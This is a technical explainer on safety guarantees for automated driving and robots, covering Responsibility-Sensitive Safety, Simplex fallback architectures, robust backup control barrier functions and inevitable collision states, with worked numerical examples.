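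The model starts from five common-sense rules:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

### The safe following distance

For the first rule, the rear car must be able to stop in time even if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The formula also assumes that the rear car reacts late and badly. It accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only moderately. The safe distance is

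d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

or zero if this is negative. The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ, the response time, which is the longest the rear car may take to start braking
- a, the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b_min, the least braking that the rear car applies afterwards
- b_max, the hardest the front car might brake

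The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, and it then brakes at 5 or more. In the worst case, it covers 15.4 metres during the response time, reaches 31.5 metres per second, and needs another 99.2 metres to stop. If the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops after 56.3 metres, so the safe distance is 58 metres. If it might brake at 10, the safe distance is 70 metres. If it could stop instantly, for example by hitting something, the rear car would need the full 115 metres.

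When the gap is shorter than the safe distance, the situation is dangerous and both cars must make the proper response. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than b_max. If two cars are approaching each other on the same stretch of road, both must brake to a stop.

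The safety proof is an induction over time. Suppose the gap is safe now. The cars cannot collide while it stays safe, so a collision could only happen after it becomes unsafe. At the moment it does, the gap equals the safe distance, which by definition is long enough for the proper response to prevent a collision, provided the front car brakes no harder than its limit. Either the gap becomes safe again and the same argument applies, or the cars stop without touching.

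The formula compares only the positions where the two cars stop, but the cars might touch earlier and then draw apart. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, rules this out by listing every way the two speeds can change as the rear car accelerates and then brakes gently while the front car brakes hard. In each case the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, so if it is positive at both moments, it is positive throughout. This argument relies on b_min being smaller than b_max.

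### Side by side, at junctions and out of sight

Two cars can collide only if they are too close both along the road and across it. A car can therefore overtake another with a small sideways gap, or follow directly behind one at a safe distance. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only if both distances are unsafe.

The safe sideways distance assumes that both cars swerve towards each other for the response time and then brake their sideways motion. The gap that remains must be at least μ, a small allowance for the wobble of any moving car. Suppose each car accelerates sideways at 0.2 metres per second squared and then brakes at 0.8, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and a μ of 10 centimetres. Two cars travelling straight ahead need 16 centimetres between them. If one is drifting towards the other at 1 metre per second, they need 1.4 metres.

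The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars travelling side by side are already too close along the road, so if one starts to drift towards the other, both must stop any sideways movement towards each other. A car that closes in from behind must brake.

If the drifting car does not respond, the fifth rule applies. The other car predicts that the drifting one will keep its current acceleration, and looks for an evasive manoeuvre that avoids the collision and ends the danger. It may brake, move away or do both, but the manoeuvre must be consistent with the car's proper response to every other car, so that it doesn't cause another crash.

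At junctions, the cars follow different routes that cross or merge, so "in front" needs a new definition. A car on a side road approaching a main road also moves sideways relative to the main road, fast enough to look like a dangerous cut-in. If every car on the main road braked for it, right of way would mean nothing. RSS therefore counts the distance as safe in three cases:

- The car without priority can stop before it enters the other route. With the example's values, a car approaching at 10 metres per second can do so from 18.6 metres, and until then the cars on the main road can drive normally.
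- One car is ahead of the other, and the one behind can stop in time if the one ahead brakes. This lets a car from the side road pull out in front of traffic that has room to stop.
- The two cars cannot reach the shared stretch of road at the same time.

If the distance then becomes unsafe, the proper response depends on which case applied just before. In the first case, the car without priority brakes. In the second, the car behind brakes. In the third, both brake.

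These definitions also implement the third rule. A green light gives a car priority, but when another car is stuck in the junction after its own light turned red, the approaching car must still brake if it has enough distance to stop.

The fourth rule concerns road users that the car cannot see. The model assumes that they do not exceed a reasonable speed, because traffic would stop if cars had to allow for a speeding car behind every corner. Suppose an automated car is turning out of a car park beside a building onto a street with a limit of 30 kilometres per hour. With the example's response time and braking, a hidden car at that speed would need 14 metres to stop. The automated car therefore creeps forward until it can see at least that far, then pulls out. If it had to allow for hidden cars at 50 kilometres per hour, it would need to see 31 metres.

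RSS has separate parameters for pedestrians. With a response time of half a second and 2 metres per second squared for both acceleration and braking, someone standing still in a residential street might move 50 centimetres before stopping, so a car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius. With the same parameters, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a distance of about 15 metres for someone running at 10 kilometres per hour, but the following-distance formula gives only about 5 metres.

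### Checking one car and one command at a time

A car in traffic could in principle have to consider every combination of its neighbours' movements. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a table of a car's surroundings, with only ten values for each of six variables per neighbouring vehicle, would need a million entries for one neighbour and 10⁶⁰ for ten.

RSS checks each neighbour separately, which works only if the proper responses never conflict. On a road whose lanes run in the same direction, the controlled car must brake at b_min or harder for a car ahead and no harder than b_max for a car behind. It can do both because b_min is smaller than b_max. It must not move left towards a neighbour on the left or right towards one on the right, so with neighbours on both sides it keeps its lateral position. At junctions, each response constrains the car only along and across its own route,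 which again prevents conflicts.

The model's strongest theorem is that no two cars ever collide if every car always makes the proper response. The proof applies the earlier induction to any pair of cars. The two start in a situation that is not dangerous, and whenever it becomes dangerous, their responses prevent a collision until the danger ends or they stop approaching each other. The argument holds for every pair because the responses do not conflict, so each car can make all of them at once. Every collision therefore involves at least one car that broke the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a world in which everyone complies a utopia, and they do not expect automated cars to share the road only with drivers who comply any time soon.

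They also show that the car needs to check only its next command. Their default emergency policy brakes as hard as possible and steers the car parallel to its lane. A state is safe if this policy would not lead to an accident for which the car is to blame. A command is cautious if the next state is safe whatever the other vehicles do in the meantime, within set limits. If the car starts in a safe state, issues only cautious commands and switches to the emergency policy when no command is cautious, it is never to blame for an accident. The proof uses the same induction as Simplex, so it places no conditions on the planner. The planner looks about ten seconds ahead and makes a new decision every tenth of a second.

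Checking that command still requires knowing what a neighbour might do until the car has stopped, which could take several seconds. The software divides this time into short intervals. For each one, it calculates the furthest forward and back that the neighbour could be and the furthest it could have moved sideways. If either range rules out an unsafe cut-in that would be the car's fault, no path can produce one in that interval. This takes a few lines of arithmetic instead of a search through an enormous number of paths. The check is somewhat cautious, since the neighbour may not be able to reach the extremes of both ranges together.

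### RSS in Simplex terms

Hasuo points out that the elements of RSS fit the Simplex architecture directly.

| Part of a Simplex design | Counterpart in RSS |
|---|---|
| Advanced controller | The planner that normally drives the car |
| Fallback controller | The proper response |
| Recoverable set | The states that are not dangerous |
| Decision module | The software that compares each gap with its safe distance, or checks the next command |
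| State where the fallback ends | Usually a standstill |

If a decision module tests the present state, the response time ρ gives it the margin it needs. In the example at 30 metres per second, a gap of 34 metres would be enough if the rear car could brake the instant the front car did. The other 25 metres cover what may happen during the half-second before it brakes. A module that checked every command and reacted within a tenth of a second would need a gap of only 39 metres. Real cars also need time to detect that the front car is braking and to build up brake pressure, so the choice of ρ cannot depend on computing speed alone.

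In RSS, unlike other Simplex designs, the fallback guarantees only that the car will not be to blame for a collision. A stopped car can still be hit by a lorry that fails to brake behind it, but the proof assumes that the lorry follows the rules. Hasuo describes the five rules as a contract that each car must follow and can rely on the others to follow, much like the parts of a single machine in Component-based Simplex.

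Each type of driving situation needs its own rule and proof, and there are very many types. Hasuo suggests using whichever rules exist. Where there is no rule, the planner drives as well as it can without a safety guarantee. The guarantee therefore covers only part of the journey, but it covers more as researchers add rules, and correct proofs remain valid.

### Choosing the numbers

The safe distance is reliable only if its parameters are accurate. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) object that braking and tyre friction vary between cars and between stretches of road. An error in b_min matters most. If the rear car keeps the 58-metre gap but on a worn surface brakes at 4 metres per second squared instead of 5, in the worst case it hits the stopped front car at 14 metres per second, about 50 kilometres per hour.

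The effect of bad weather on the safe distance depends on both cars' braking, because the formula subtracts the front car's stopping distance from the rear car's. If rain reduced both cars' braking by 40 per cent, the safe distance would rise from 58 to 87 metres. If only the rear car were on a wet patch, it would rise to 125 metres. An automated car that relied on its own estimate of the friction would therefore also need to know about the road under the car ahead.

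One reply is to use cautious values everywhere, but the longer gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. With cars 5 metres long travelling at 30 metres per second, a lane carries about 1,700 cars an hour at a gap of 58 metres and 900 at 115 metres. Human drivers also tend to cut into large gaps, and the car then has to slow down to restore the distance. Another reply is to vary the parameters, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do by allowing the emergency braking rate to depend on the weather and the road. This helps if the car can detect the change in conditions in time.

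The safe distance at 30 metres per second varies a good deal with moderate changes to the example:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 58 m |
| The response time is 1 second instead of 0.5 | 84 m |
| The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 5 | 83 m |
| The rear car never accelerates during the response time | 49 m |
| The rear car never accelerates and brakes at 8 m/s², like the front car | 15 m |

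Recordings of everyday driving can help to choose values. Hasuo quotes a set from a calibration study by Xu, Wang and Wu (2020), with a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 metres per second squared for the rear car and 8 for the front. At 30 metres per second, these values give a safe following distance of 70 metres. This is longer than in the example because the gentler braking outweighs the quicker response. Calibration can show which values resemble normal driving, but not how much risk the public should accept, and values that match what drivers do also reproduce their habit of following too closely.

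Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the final values to discussions with regulators. Part of that work has moved to the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards. Hasuo singled out the IEEE's work on standard 2846 among the attempts to build on RSS. The standard, published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption a safety model has to make about other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. It does not fix the values, so two manufacturers can both follow it and keep quite different following distances.

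The formula also needs correct measurements of distance and speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three sensing systems based on different technologies, with a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each system misses a danger with probability p and raises a false alarm with probability p, the vote goes wrong with probability at most

6 × c × p²

where c is 1 if the systems fail independently and larger if they tend to fail together. With p at one in 100,000 per hour and c at 1, the result is six in ten billion, below the target of one in a billion. Engineers could then test each system for around 100,000 hours instead of testing the whole for a billion. But this depends heavily on c. If two systems failed together a hundred times as often as chance would suggest, the bound would be 60 times the target. The paper argues that cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance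 with laser light, make different kinds of mistake in bad weather. It gives no measurement of c.

### Who counts as responsible

RSS can also help to decide who caused a crash. Investigators find the last moment at which the situation became dangerous and check which car failed to respond properly. Hasuo considers this valuable to manufacturers, who otherwise face unpredictable liability. He cites a Mobileye study that applied the model to the crash types in a catalogue from the US road safety regulator.

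The method may blame the wrong party. In one formulation of the model, if a car cuts in at an unsafe distance, both cars share the blame unless one was clearly nearer the centre of the lane and was not moving sideways faster than the other. Applying this rule requires a threshold in centimetres for "clearly", so a tiny difference in position can change who is at fault. Sensor errors can also lead to misplaced blame. If an automated car brakes hard because its sensors falsely detect an obstacle, and a car following too closely hits it, the rules blame the rear car, although the crash would not have happened without the sensor error.

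A rule can also excuse behaviour that many people would consider careless. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian waiting at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches with a green light. The car can drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible, even though a careful driver might have slowed down for a small child standing at the kerb.

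Under RSS, even a car with priority must avoid a crash if it can. The priorities can also change with the setting. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority, so cars must be ready to stop for them. These rules are choices about how much care people owe one another, and the theorems take them as given. Hasuo proves that his rule for following another car prevents collisions, but says the argument that it satisfies the five principles is informal because the principles have no exact definition.

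### Rules that reach a destination

The original rules prevent collisions but don't help a car reach its destination. Suppose a car on a motorway has to stop at a particular place on the hard shoulder, two lanes away. If its fallback only brakes, the car may avoid a collision but stop in a traffic lane. Reaching the shoulder sometimes requires accelerating to merge ahead of another car.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) combines the original rules with goal-aware rules that the same group had developed earlier. A goal-aware rule guarantees that the car avoids collisions and stops at the chosen place, but it relies on a stronger assumption, that the surrounding cars keep a constant speed. If one of them brakes, the guarantee no longer applies.

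Their solution is a layered Simplex architecture with two fallbacks. The planner drives by default. If the car is about to lose the ability to reach the shoulder under the goal-aware rule, that rule takes over. If another car changes speed, or a gap is about to become too short, the original RSS rule takes over from the goal-aware one and brakes. Control returns to the higher layers under stricter conditions, to prevent chattering (rapid switching back and forth).

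Eberhart and colleagues prove two guarantees for this design:

- If the other cars keep a constant speed within the legal limits, the car avoids collisions and stops at the chosen place.
- If they change speed, the car still avoids collisions, provided that the cars behind it keep a safe distance.

The proofs use a formal logic for programs that control moving machines. Each statement has five parts: an assumption that holds throughout, a condition at the start, the program, a condition at the end, and a guarantee that holds throughout. For one car following another, the assumption limits how the front car may brake, and the starting condition is that the gap exceeds the safe distance. The program brakes the rear car, the final condition is that the rear car has stopped, and the guarantee is that the cars never touch.

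Researchers can prove such a statement for each rule separately and then combine the proofs. To do so, they must show that whenever the first program stops early, the car's state satisfies the second program's starting condition. A Simplex decision module places the same requirement on the next state. Meeting this requirement lets engineers add a layer without redoing the whole proof.

The car must also finish pulling over instead of switching between controllers forever. Eberhart and colleagues either limit the number of switches, after which the fallback keeps control, or give the fallback a dwell time and a deadline after which it keeps control. Either way the manoeuvre always ends, but the car may stop in the wrong place if the original RSS rule is left in control.

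The design was tested in simulation with a research planner from Mazda. The automated car was travelling at 14 metres per second, with one car alongside it and another 30 metres ahead, both travelling at 10. It had to stop on the shoulder 180 metres ahead. The goal-aware rule took control and began accelerating the car to merge in front of the one alongside. After one second, the car ahead braked at 3 metres per second squared for half a second, so the original RSS rule took control and braked. After 3.5 seconds the goal-aware rule resumed control. The automated car could still merge in front, and it reached the stopping place.

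In a second run the stopping place was 120 metres away and the car ahead braked for two seconds. Merging in front was no longer safe, so under the goal-aware rule the controlled car braked, merged behind, and again stopped where it should. There were no collisions in any run. In every run where the other cars didn't brake, the controlled car reached the shoulder, as the first guarantee requires.

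The paper does not give the number of simulations, so the results illustrate the design but do not measure how often it would get the car to the shoulder when other drivers brake. The proofs also use a simplified road, on which a vehicle is either in a lane or halfway between two. They assume that the car's software behaves like the program in the proof, and the programs leave out sensor errors. The goal-aware layer depends on drivers holding an exact speed, which few do in real motorway traffic. An engineer would have to allow small changes in speed before the layer could act for more than a moment.

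## What must be true for the guarantee to hold

When a decision module approves a command, the system's safety depends on the fallback still being able to recover the system. This requires a model that is accurate to within a known bound. The module must have the system's current state, and the check and any switch must happen on time. No single fault may disable both controllers. The system must also start in a recoverable state, and the fallback must be able to keep it in one.

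### The model is accurate to within a known bound

At 20 metres per second, an unknown disturbance of up to 0.3 metres per second squared can raise the car's stopping distance from 33.3 metres to as much as 35.1. A filter that simulates the fallback must account for this disturbance. In *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024), van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues surround the simulated path with a tube that widens as the simulation runs. They require the whole tube to stay in the safe set and its far end to lie in the backup set. The true path is inside the tube, so it is safe too. They tested the method in simulation on a plant like the car and on a spacecraft with a limit on how fast it may rotate.

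The wider the tube, the fewer states pass the test. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* gives a bound on the width that works for almost any plant. Suppose that unknown influences can change the plant's motion by at most d, and that under the fallback two neighbouring paths separate at no more than L times their present distance per second. After τ seconds, the radius of the tube is

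d × (e^(Lτ) − 1) / L

For the car, d is 0.3 and L is 1, so the radius grows to 8 metres over a 3.3-second stop, although the disturbance can add only 1.8 metres to the stopping distance. Over a 10-second recovery, the radius would grow to 6.6 kilometres. According to the paper, the bound can be too cautious for long simulations. A fallback that makes neighbouring paths converge, as a steering controller does when it returns a robot to a fixed line, allows a much narrower tube.

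The software can also reduce the uncertainty by estimating the unknown influence while the machine runs. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds margins that depend on the estimator's error, and works with any estimator that has an error bound. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* does the same for unknown constants such as a machine's mass. Engineers supply a range for each constant. The software can start from the middle of the range, with half its width as the error bound, and reduce the bound as measurements arrive.

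In the paper's simulation, a quadrotor had to stay away from a wall and above a minimum height. It was about 59 per cent heavier than its model, and five other constants were uncertain. A filter that relied on the wrong model intervened too late, and the quadrotor sank below the minimum height. The adaptive filter kept it within the limits. For comparison, a car 59 per cent heavier than its model, with the same braking force, would need 53 metres to stop instead of 33.3. The paper shows a single flight and does not measure how much of the safe set the margins removed. In theory, the margins vanish as the estimates of the constants converge, so the loss is temporary.

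That convergence depends on how the machine moves. If a car never brakes, for example, its controller gets no data about the brakes, so the error bound stays valid but does not shrink. The constants must also stay fixed and lie within the ranges the engineers supplied, and the fallback must be able to keep the machine inside the backup set for every value in those ranges.

Tightening can also make the conditions impossible to satisfy. The margins are largest at the start, when they may leave no state that passes. Later, there may be no command within the plant's limits that satisfies the tightened conditions, because the smaller set need not be controlled invariant. The state is then still inside the original set, so the fallback can take over and keep the plant there.

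### The module knows the state

Sensor error affects the prediction because the simulation starts from the wrong state and because, during a real recovery, the fallback would choose its commands from wrong measurements. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* accounts for both errors with a tube around the path simulated from the estimated state. The tube starts as wide as the largest possible estimation error. New measurements would correct the estimate during a real recovery, but the simulation runs before they exist.

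The paper simulates a spacecraft that must not rotate faster than 5.7 degrees per second. The bound on the estimator's error started at 1.1 degrees per second and fell to about 0.2 as measurements accumulated. The filter therefore must keep the estimated rate below about 4.6 degrees per second at the start and can later let it rise to about 5.5. A standard backup filter that treated the estimate as exact let the spacecraft exceed its limit, while the new filter did not.

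The proof requires bounds on the sensor noise and on the estimation error inside the backup set. The second requirement affects the choice of backup set. The paper suggests that a robot that navigates by camera could use a place with many visual landmarks.

This proof assumes an exact model, while van Wijk and colleagues' 2024 proof assumes an exact state. A real machine has both kinds of error, so neither proof alone covers it. For the car, the two margins add. Before allowing a tenth of a second of full acceleration at 20 metres per second, the module needs a gap of 36.4 metres if the model and state are exact. It needs 39.5 metres with an unknown disturbance of 0.3 metres per second squared and sensor errors of up to 0.5 metres and 0.2 metres per second. For a nonlinear plant, someone would have to prove that a combined tube contains the true path.

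### The check and the switch happen on time

Suppose the car's brakes take effect 0.2 seconds later than the module allows for. At 20 metres per second, the car covers 4 metres in that time. If it is accelerating at 3 metres per second squared, it also gains 0.6 metres per second, which adds another 2 metres to its stopping distance. The delay adds 6 metres in total, so the module should require a gap of 42.5 metres instead of 36.4. If it still passes the command at 36.4 metres, the car hits the wall at 8.6 metres per second, or 31 kilometres per hour. The added distance is proportional to speed, so at 30 metres per second the same delay adds 9 metres.

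A fixed delay requires only a margin like this one. Variable delays are harder because the module has to allow for the longest. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) reduces the work that must finish on time by changing the order of work in each control cycle. The fallback computes its command first and places it in the buffer that the actuators read. The advanced controller runs next. The decision module runs last and replaces the fallback's command only if the advanced controller's command passes the check. If the advanced controller or the check is late, the fallback's command is already in place.

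Engineers then have to prove only that the fallback meets its deadlines. They use response-time analysis, which adds the fallback's longest running time to the longest running times of everything that can interrupt it. The result is only as reliable as those figures, which can be much higher than the average. For the delivery robot described earlier, the slowest check took nearly 150 times as long as the average one.

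### No single fault disables both controllers

Suppose the advanced controller and the fallback each fail once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. If one failure in a hundred comes from something they share, such as a power supply, they fail together about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often.

The operating system is one part that the advanced controller may share with the fallback and the decision module. Abdi and colleagues point out that the original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the advanced controller. An operating system crash can also stop the fallback and the decision module. A variant called system-level Simplex runs these two on separate hardware, so a crash on the main computer cannot stop them.

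Abdi and colleagues instead use one processor and restart it, because many of the small computers in cars, aircraft and factories can restart very quickly. Each time a safety-critical program finishes, it saves the finish time in memory that survives a restart. A monitoring program compares these times with the deadlines and, if the deadlines were met, resets a watchdog, a hardware timer that restarts the computer when it runs out. If the operating system hangs, the monitoring program cannot reset the timer, so the computer restarts. It then loads a clean copy of all its software from read-only memory and reruns any critical program that had not finished.

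The schedule must leave enough time to rerun programs after a restart. In one of the paper's examples, three programs share a processor. They need 1, 2 and 4 units of time and run every 3, 8 and 22 units. Without a fault, the longest program finishes at time 12. If the computer restarts just before time 10, that program loses the 3 units of work it has done and misses its deadline at 22, even if the restart itself takes no time. Abdi and colleagues therefore work out which sets of programs can meet their deadlines despite a restart at any moment.

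Restarting the car's computer causes a delay like the one in the previous example. If the last command was to accelerate and the restart took 0.2 seconds, the car would need another 6 metres. The method also assumes that a fault can stop the fallback's commands but cannot change them, that sensor readings stay correct, and that faults are far enough apart for every critical program to run in between. Restarting does not fix a dead power supply or a broken processor.

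Engineers can also isolate the controllers from each other in software. In *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018) did this on a small quadcopter that ran on a Raspberry Pi computer. They put the advanced controller in a container, which limits a program to the resources assigned to it. The container could use only one of the computer's four processor cores, and the fallback ran outside it. They attacked the system from inside the container during indoor flights.

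| Attack from inside the container | What happened |
|---|---|
| Heavy use of memory, with no limit on memory traffic | The quadcopter drifted and crashed |
| The same attack, with a limit on each core's memory traffic | It oscillated briefly and steadied |
| A flood of network packets to the fallback's side | It circled more and more widely until the monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied it |
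| Shutting down the advanced controller | The monitor noticed the missing commands and switched to the fallback |

The crash occurred even though the attacker had its own core, because all four cores use the same memory. Engineers therefore have to look for every resource that the controllers share, including those not separated by a software boundary.

Both sides of the prototype still ran the same open-source autopilot, PX4, so a bug in shared code could affect both. They also used the same sensors and the same unverified Linux system. Chen and colleagues recommend a verified operating system but found no autopilot hardware that worked with one. Their monitor switches to the fallback when the aircraft's tilt differs too much from the intended tilt, or when commands stop arriving. It does not check whether the state is recoverable, so the flights show that the fallback recovered from these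 attacks, but not that it could recover from every state the monitor allows.

Isolating software does not help if both controllers and the module rely on the same faulty sensor. Suppose the car's only distance sensor overstates the gap by 10 metres. The module allows full acceleration at a measured gap of 36.4 metres when the true gap is 26.4. Even if the car brakes fully one step later, it hits the wall at 11 metres per second, although both controllers and the module worked as designed. The remedy is to use several kinds of sensor, as in the three-sensor vote proposed with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but how well this works depends on how rarely the sensors fail together.

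### The system starts recoverable and the fallback is strong enough

Engineers can usually ensure that the system starts in a recoverable state. For example, a car can start parked, or the module can be designed not to hand over control until it has confirmed that the current state is recoverable. It is harder to prove that the fallback can handle every state the module accepts. Without that proof, the module may switch to the fallback too late.

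In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happened in simulated adaptive cruise control, which follows the car ahead. The advanced controllers were neural networks that no longer learned. The safety rule required a gap of at least 3 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds. Every tenth of a second, a filter searched for the command closest to the network's that would satisfy the rule at the next step, with a small margin. The command had to satisfy the rule in several models that differed in the car's weight, the road's slope, and engine and brake strength. If the filter found no such command, the car braked fully.

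Over 180 runs, or 90,000 steps, the filter triggered emergency braking 1,224 times. On 412 of these steps, the optimiser failed although full braking would have satisfied the filter's condition. On the other 812, no command, not even full braking, would have satisfied it under every model. The condition was stricter than the rule because it included a margin, but on 439 of the 812 steps the actual gap was too short for the rule as well. None of the emergency steps was a collision. The car kept to the rule throughout 149 of the 180 runs with the filter and 28 without it. Without the filter, 82 runs ended in a collision.

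Full braking can fail to maintain the gap the rule requires. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, where the rule requires a gap of 33 metres, and the car ahead is travelling at a steady 12. Full braking, at about 4 metres per second squared, reduces the required gap by 6 metres every second, but the actual gap initially closes at 8 metres per second. If the car starts braking with exactly 33 metres, it falls short of the rule by up to half a metre over the next second. It does not crash, because the gap closes by only 8 metres before the two cars' speeds match.

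The filter can let the car reach this state because, like the module that checked only for a positive gap to the wall, it does not check whether the next state is recoverable. Zhou and colleagues also tested a filter that, like a control barrier function, limits how quickly the spare gap can shrink, in this case by at most a fifth of its current size per step. In the example, this filter starts braking with 4 metres to spare and never needs more than about 3.1 metres per second squared. It kept the rule in 170 of the 180 runs, compared with 124 for a filter that only checked the next state, without a margin. The stricter filter still needed emergency braking on 0.9 per cent of steps, so limiting the rate made failure rarer but did not prove that the fallback would always work.

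All of these runs gave the filter the exact state, so they do not test the effect of sensor errors.

### What engineers can prove and what they can only measure

Each condition has a part that mathematics can settle and a part that depends on the physical machine.

| Condition | What engineers can prove | What they have to measure | How a mistake would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | That the margin is large enough if the error stays within its bound | The bound on the error | The next state differs from the prediction by more than the bound |
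| Known state | That the estimate stays close to the truth if the sensor noise is bounded | The noise, in all the conditions the machine will meet | Different kinds of sensor disagree; with only one sensor, there may be no sign |
| On-time action | That the fallback meets its deadlines if no program exceeds its longest running time | Running times and the delay in the brakes or other actuators | Commands arrive late or a watchdog runs out |
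| No shared fault | That one program cannot interfere with another, if the hardware and operating system work correctly | How often parts fail together | Often nothing until both controllers fail |
| Recoverable start and strong fallback | That the fallback keeps the recoverable set forward invariant in the model | Whether the brakes or other actuators deliver the assumed force | The safety margin keeps shrinking while the fallback acts |

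An inaccurate model is the easiest mistake to catch, because the software predicts the next state at every step and can compare the prediction with what happens. Zhou and colleagues' results show why engineers should make this comparison on the journeys they care about. The researchers set the filter's margin from the prediction errors in 500 sample steps of ordinary cruising, so that it would cover at least 90 per cent of single steps. In a separate test it covered 97 per cent. But the error stayed within the margin throughout only 48 per cent of 100-step runs and none of the 500-step runs.

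Almost all the large errors occurred while the car ahead was speeding up or slowing down. In the model, that car's speed was constant, so when it braked at 4 metres per second squared, the error reached more than four times the margin. Zhou and colleagues then added the car's braking and acceleration to the model. The largest error fell to less than a hundredth of its previous size, and the margin covered the error in all 120 runs they inspected. However, they made this change after seeing the errors, and they used the simulated car's own braking and acceleration values, which engineers would not know in advance on a real road.

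## States and places with no safe fallback

Every design so far starts in a recoverable state and moves only to other recoverable states. But some states are unrecoverable under any fallback, and in some places a stopped machine is safe only for a while.

Fraichard and Asama (2003) introduced inevitable collision states in *Inevitable collision states*. From such a state, the robot eventually hits something, whatever trajectory it follows. When the only rule is to avoid collisions, the viability kernel contains every state from which some sequence of commands keeps the robot clear forever. Inevitable collision states are therefore exactly the states outside the kernel, as Bouguerra, Fraichard and Fezari (2015) note in *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*.

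*The region of inevitable collision*, part of a textbook on motion planning, notes that at low speeds the states from which a collision is inevitable are almost the same as the collision states themselves, but that their number grows with speed. For a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared as it drives toward a wall, these states extend 33 centimetres from the wall at 2 metres per second and 133 metres at 40 metres per second.

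The definition covers every possible command, not only those a particular fallback can give. Suppose two cars 50 metres apart approach each other, each at 20 metres per second. They need a combined 66.7 metres to stop, so braking cannot prevent a crash. Without braking, they would meet in 1.25 seconds, and a car that steers with a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared moves 3.1 metres in that time. If there is room beside the road, the crash is avoidable, even though a fallback that only brakes cannot prevent it.

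*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to test driving software in simulation. A crash that no driver could have avoided is not evidence of a flaw in the software, so the method searches for scenes in which the software crashes although braking or steering could have prevented it. It scores each scene by comparing the gap between the cars with the distance needed under maximum braking, and allows for how far the cars could move sideways before impact. The search raised the collision rate by 6.2 percentage points over other methods, and software retrained on the scenes it found crashed less often. The score is an approximation that treats forward and sideways motion separately, so it can misjudge scenes near the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable crashes.

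### Why moving obstacles need the whole future

A check on a car approaching a wall can end when the car stops. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, shows why this is not enough when obstacles move. Suppose a robot on a straight track can brake and reverse at 6 metres per second squared. It is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an object that approaches at 10. To escape, the robot has to stop and then reverse until it is moving backwards as fast as the object. With v for the robot's speed, v_b for the object's and a for the braking, this takes

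(v + v_b)² / (2 × a)

or 75 metres, compared with 33.3 for a fixed object.

From 73 metres, the collision is certain, but under full braking it happens only after 4.2 seconds, so a planner that looks four seconds ahead finds a collision-free path and accepts the state. Looking further ahead does not solve the problem in general. If the robot could reverse at only 9 metres per second, the object would gain on it by 1 metre every second, and a robot with a 300-metre lead would crash after five minutes.

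Fraichard concludes that a robot must consider its own dynamics, consider the future movement of the objects around it, and reason over an unlimited time horizon. He examines museum guide robots and an automated wheelchair that had operated in crowds without noticeable collisions. All of them broke at least one of these rules. For example, some treated a walking visitor as a fixed object. Fraichard conjectures that the visitors avoided the robots. If he is right, a robot's good safety record among people is partly due to those people avoiding it.

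It is impossible to check infinitely many trajectories of infinite length, so engineers usually choose a few evasive ones and treat a state as lost if none of them avoids a collision. The obvious choice is braking among fixed obstacles and circling for an aircraft. Near a moving obstacle, a robot can match the obstacle's velocity. Checking only a few trajectories errs towards caution, but if they are poorly chosen, nearly every state counts as lost. *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis* (Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues, 2014) computes reachable sets instead of sampling commands, and gives an algorithm for static surroundings.

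Another approach is to compute the viability kernel by repeated deletion, with time as an extra state variable so that the table records where each obstacle will be. But the table has to end at some time T, and every trajectory eventually runs past it. The procedure therefore deletes the states at T, then those one step earlier, and so on until none are left. Bouguerra and colleagues found two cases in which they can avoid this. If the obstacles stop moving or leave for good by T, the time variable can stay at T. If the obstacles repeat their movements, as a revolving door does, the time variable can return to zero. In all other cases, the method finds only the states from which the robot can stay safe until T.

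The original algorithm could also accept states from which the robot would crash, because it rounded each predicted state to a nearby grid point. In *Viability-Based Guaranteed Safe Robot Navigation*, Bouguerra, Fraichard and Fezari (2018) build the grid from the robot's own movements, so every command ends exactly on a grid point, and they check the path between points. In seven simulated scenarios with a simple robot, the robot never broke its constraints. This method needs more computation than computing a few evasive trajectories.

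All of this assumes that the obstacles' future motion is known. If only a person's top speed is known, the cautious model is a growing disc that covers everywhere the person could have reached. In a room 20 metres across, someone who walks at up to 2 metres per second could be anywhere within ten seconds. No fixed plan stays outside the disc forever, so every state counts as an inevitable collision state, even when the robot is parked in a corner.

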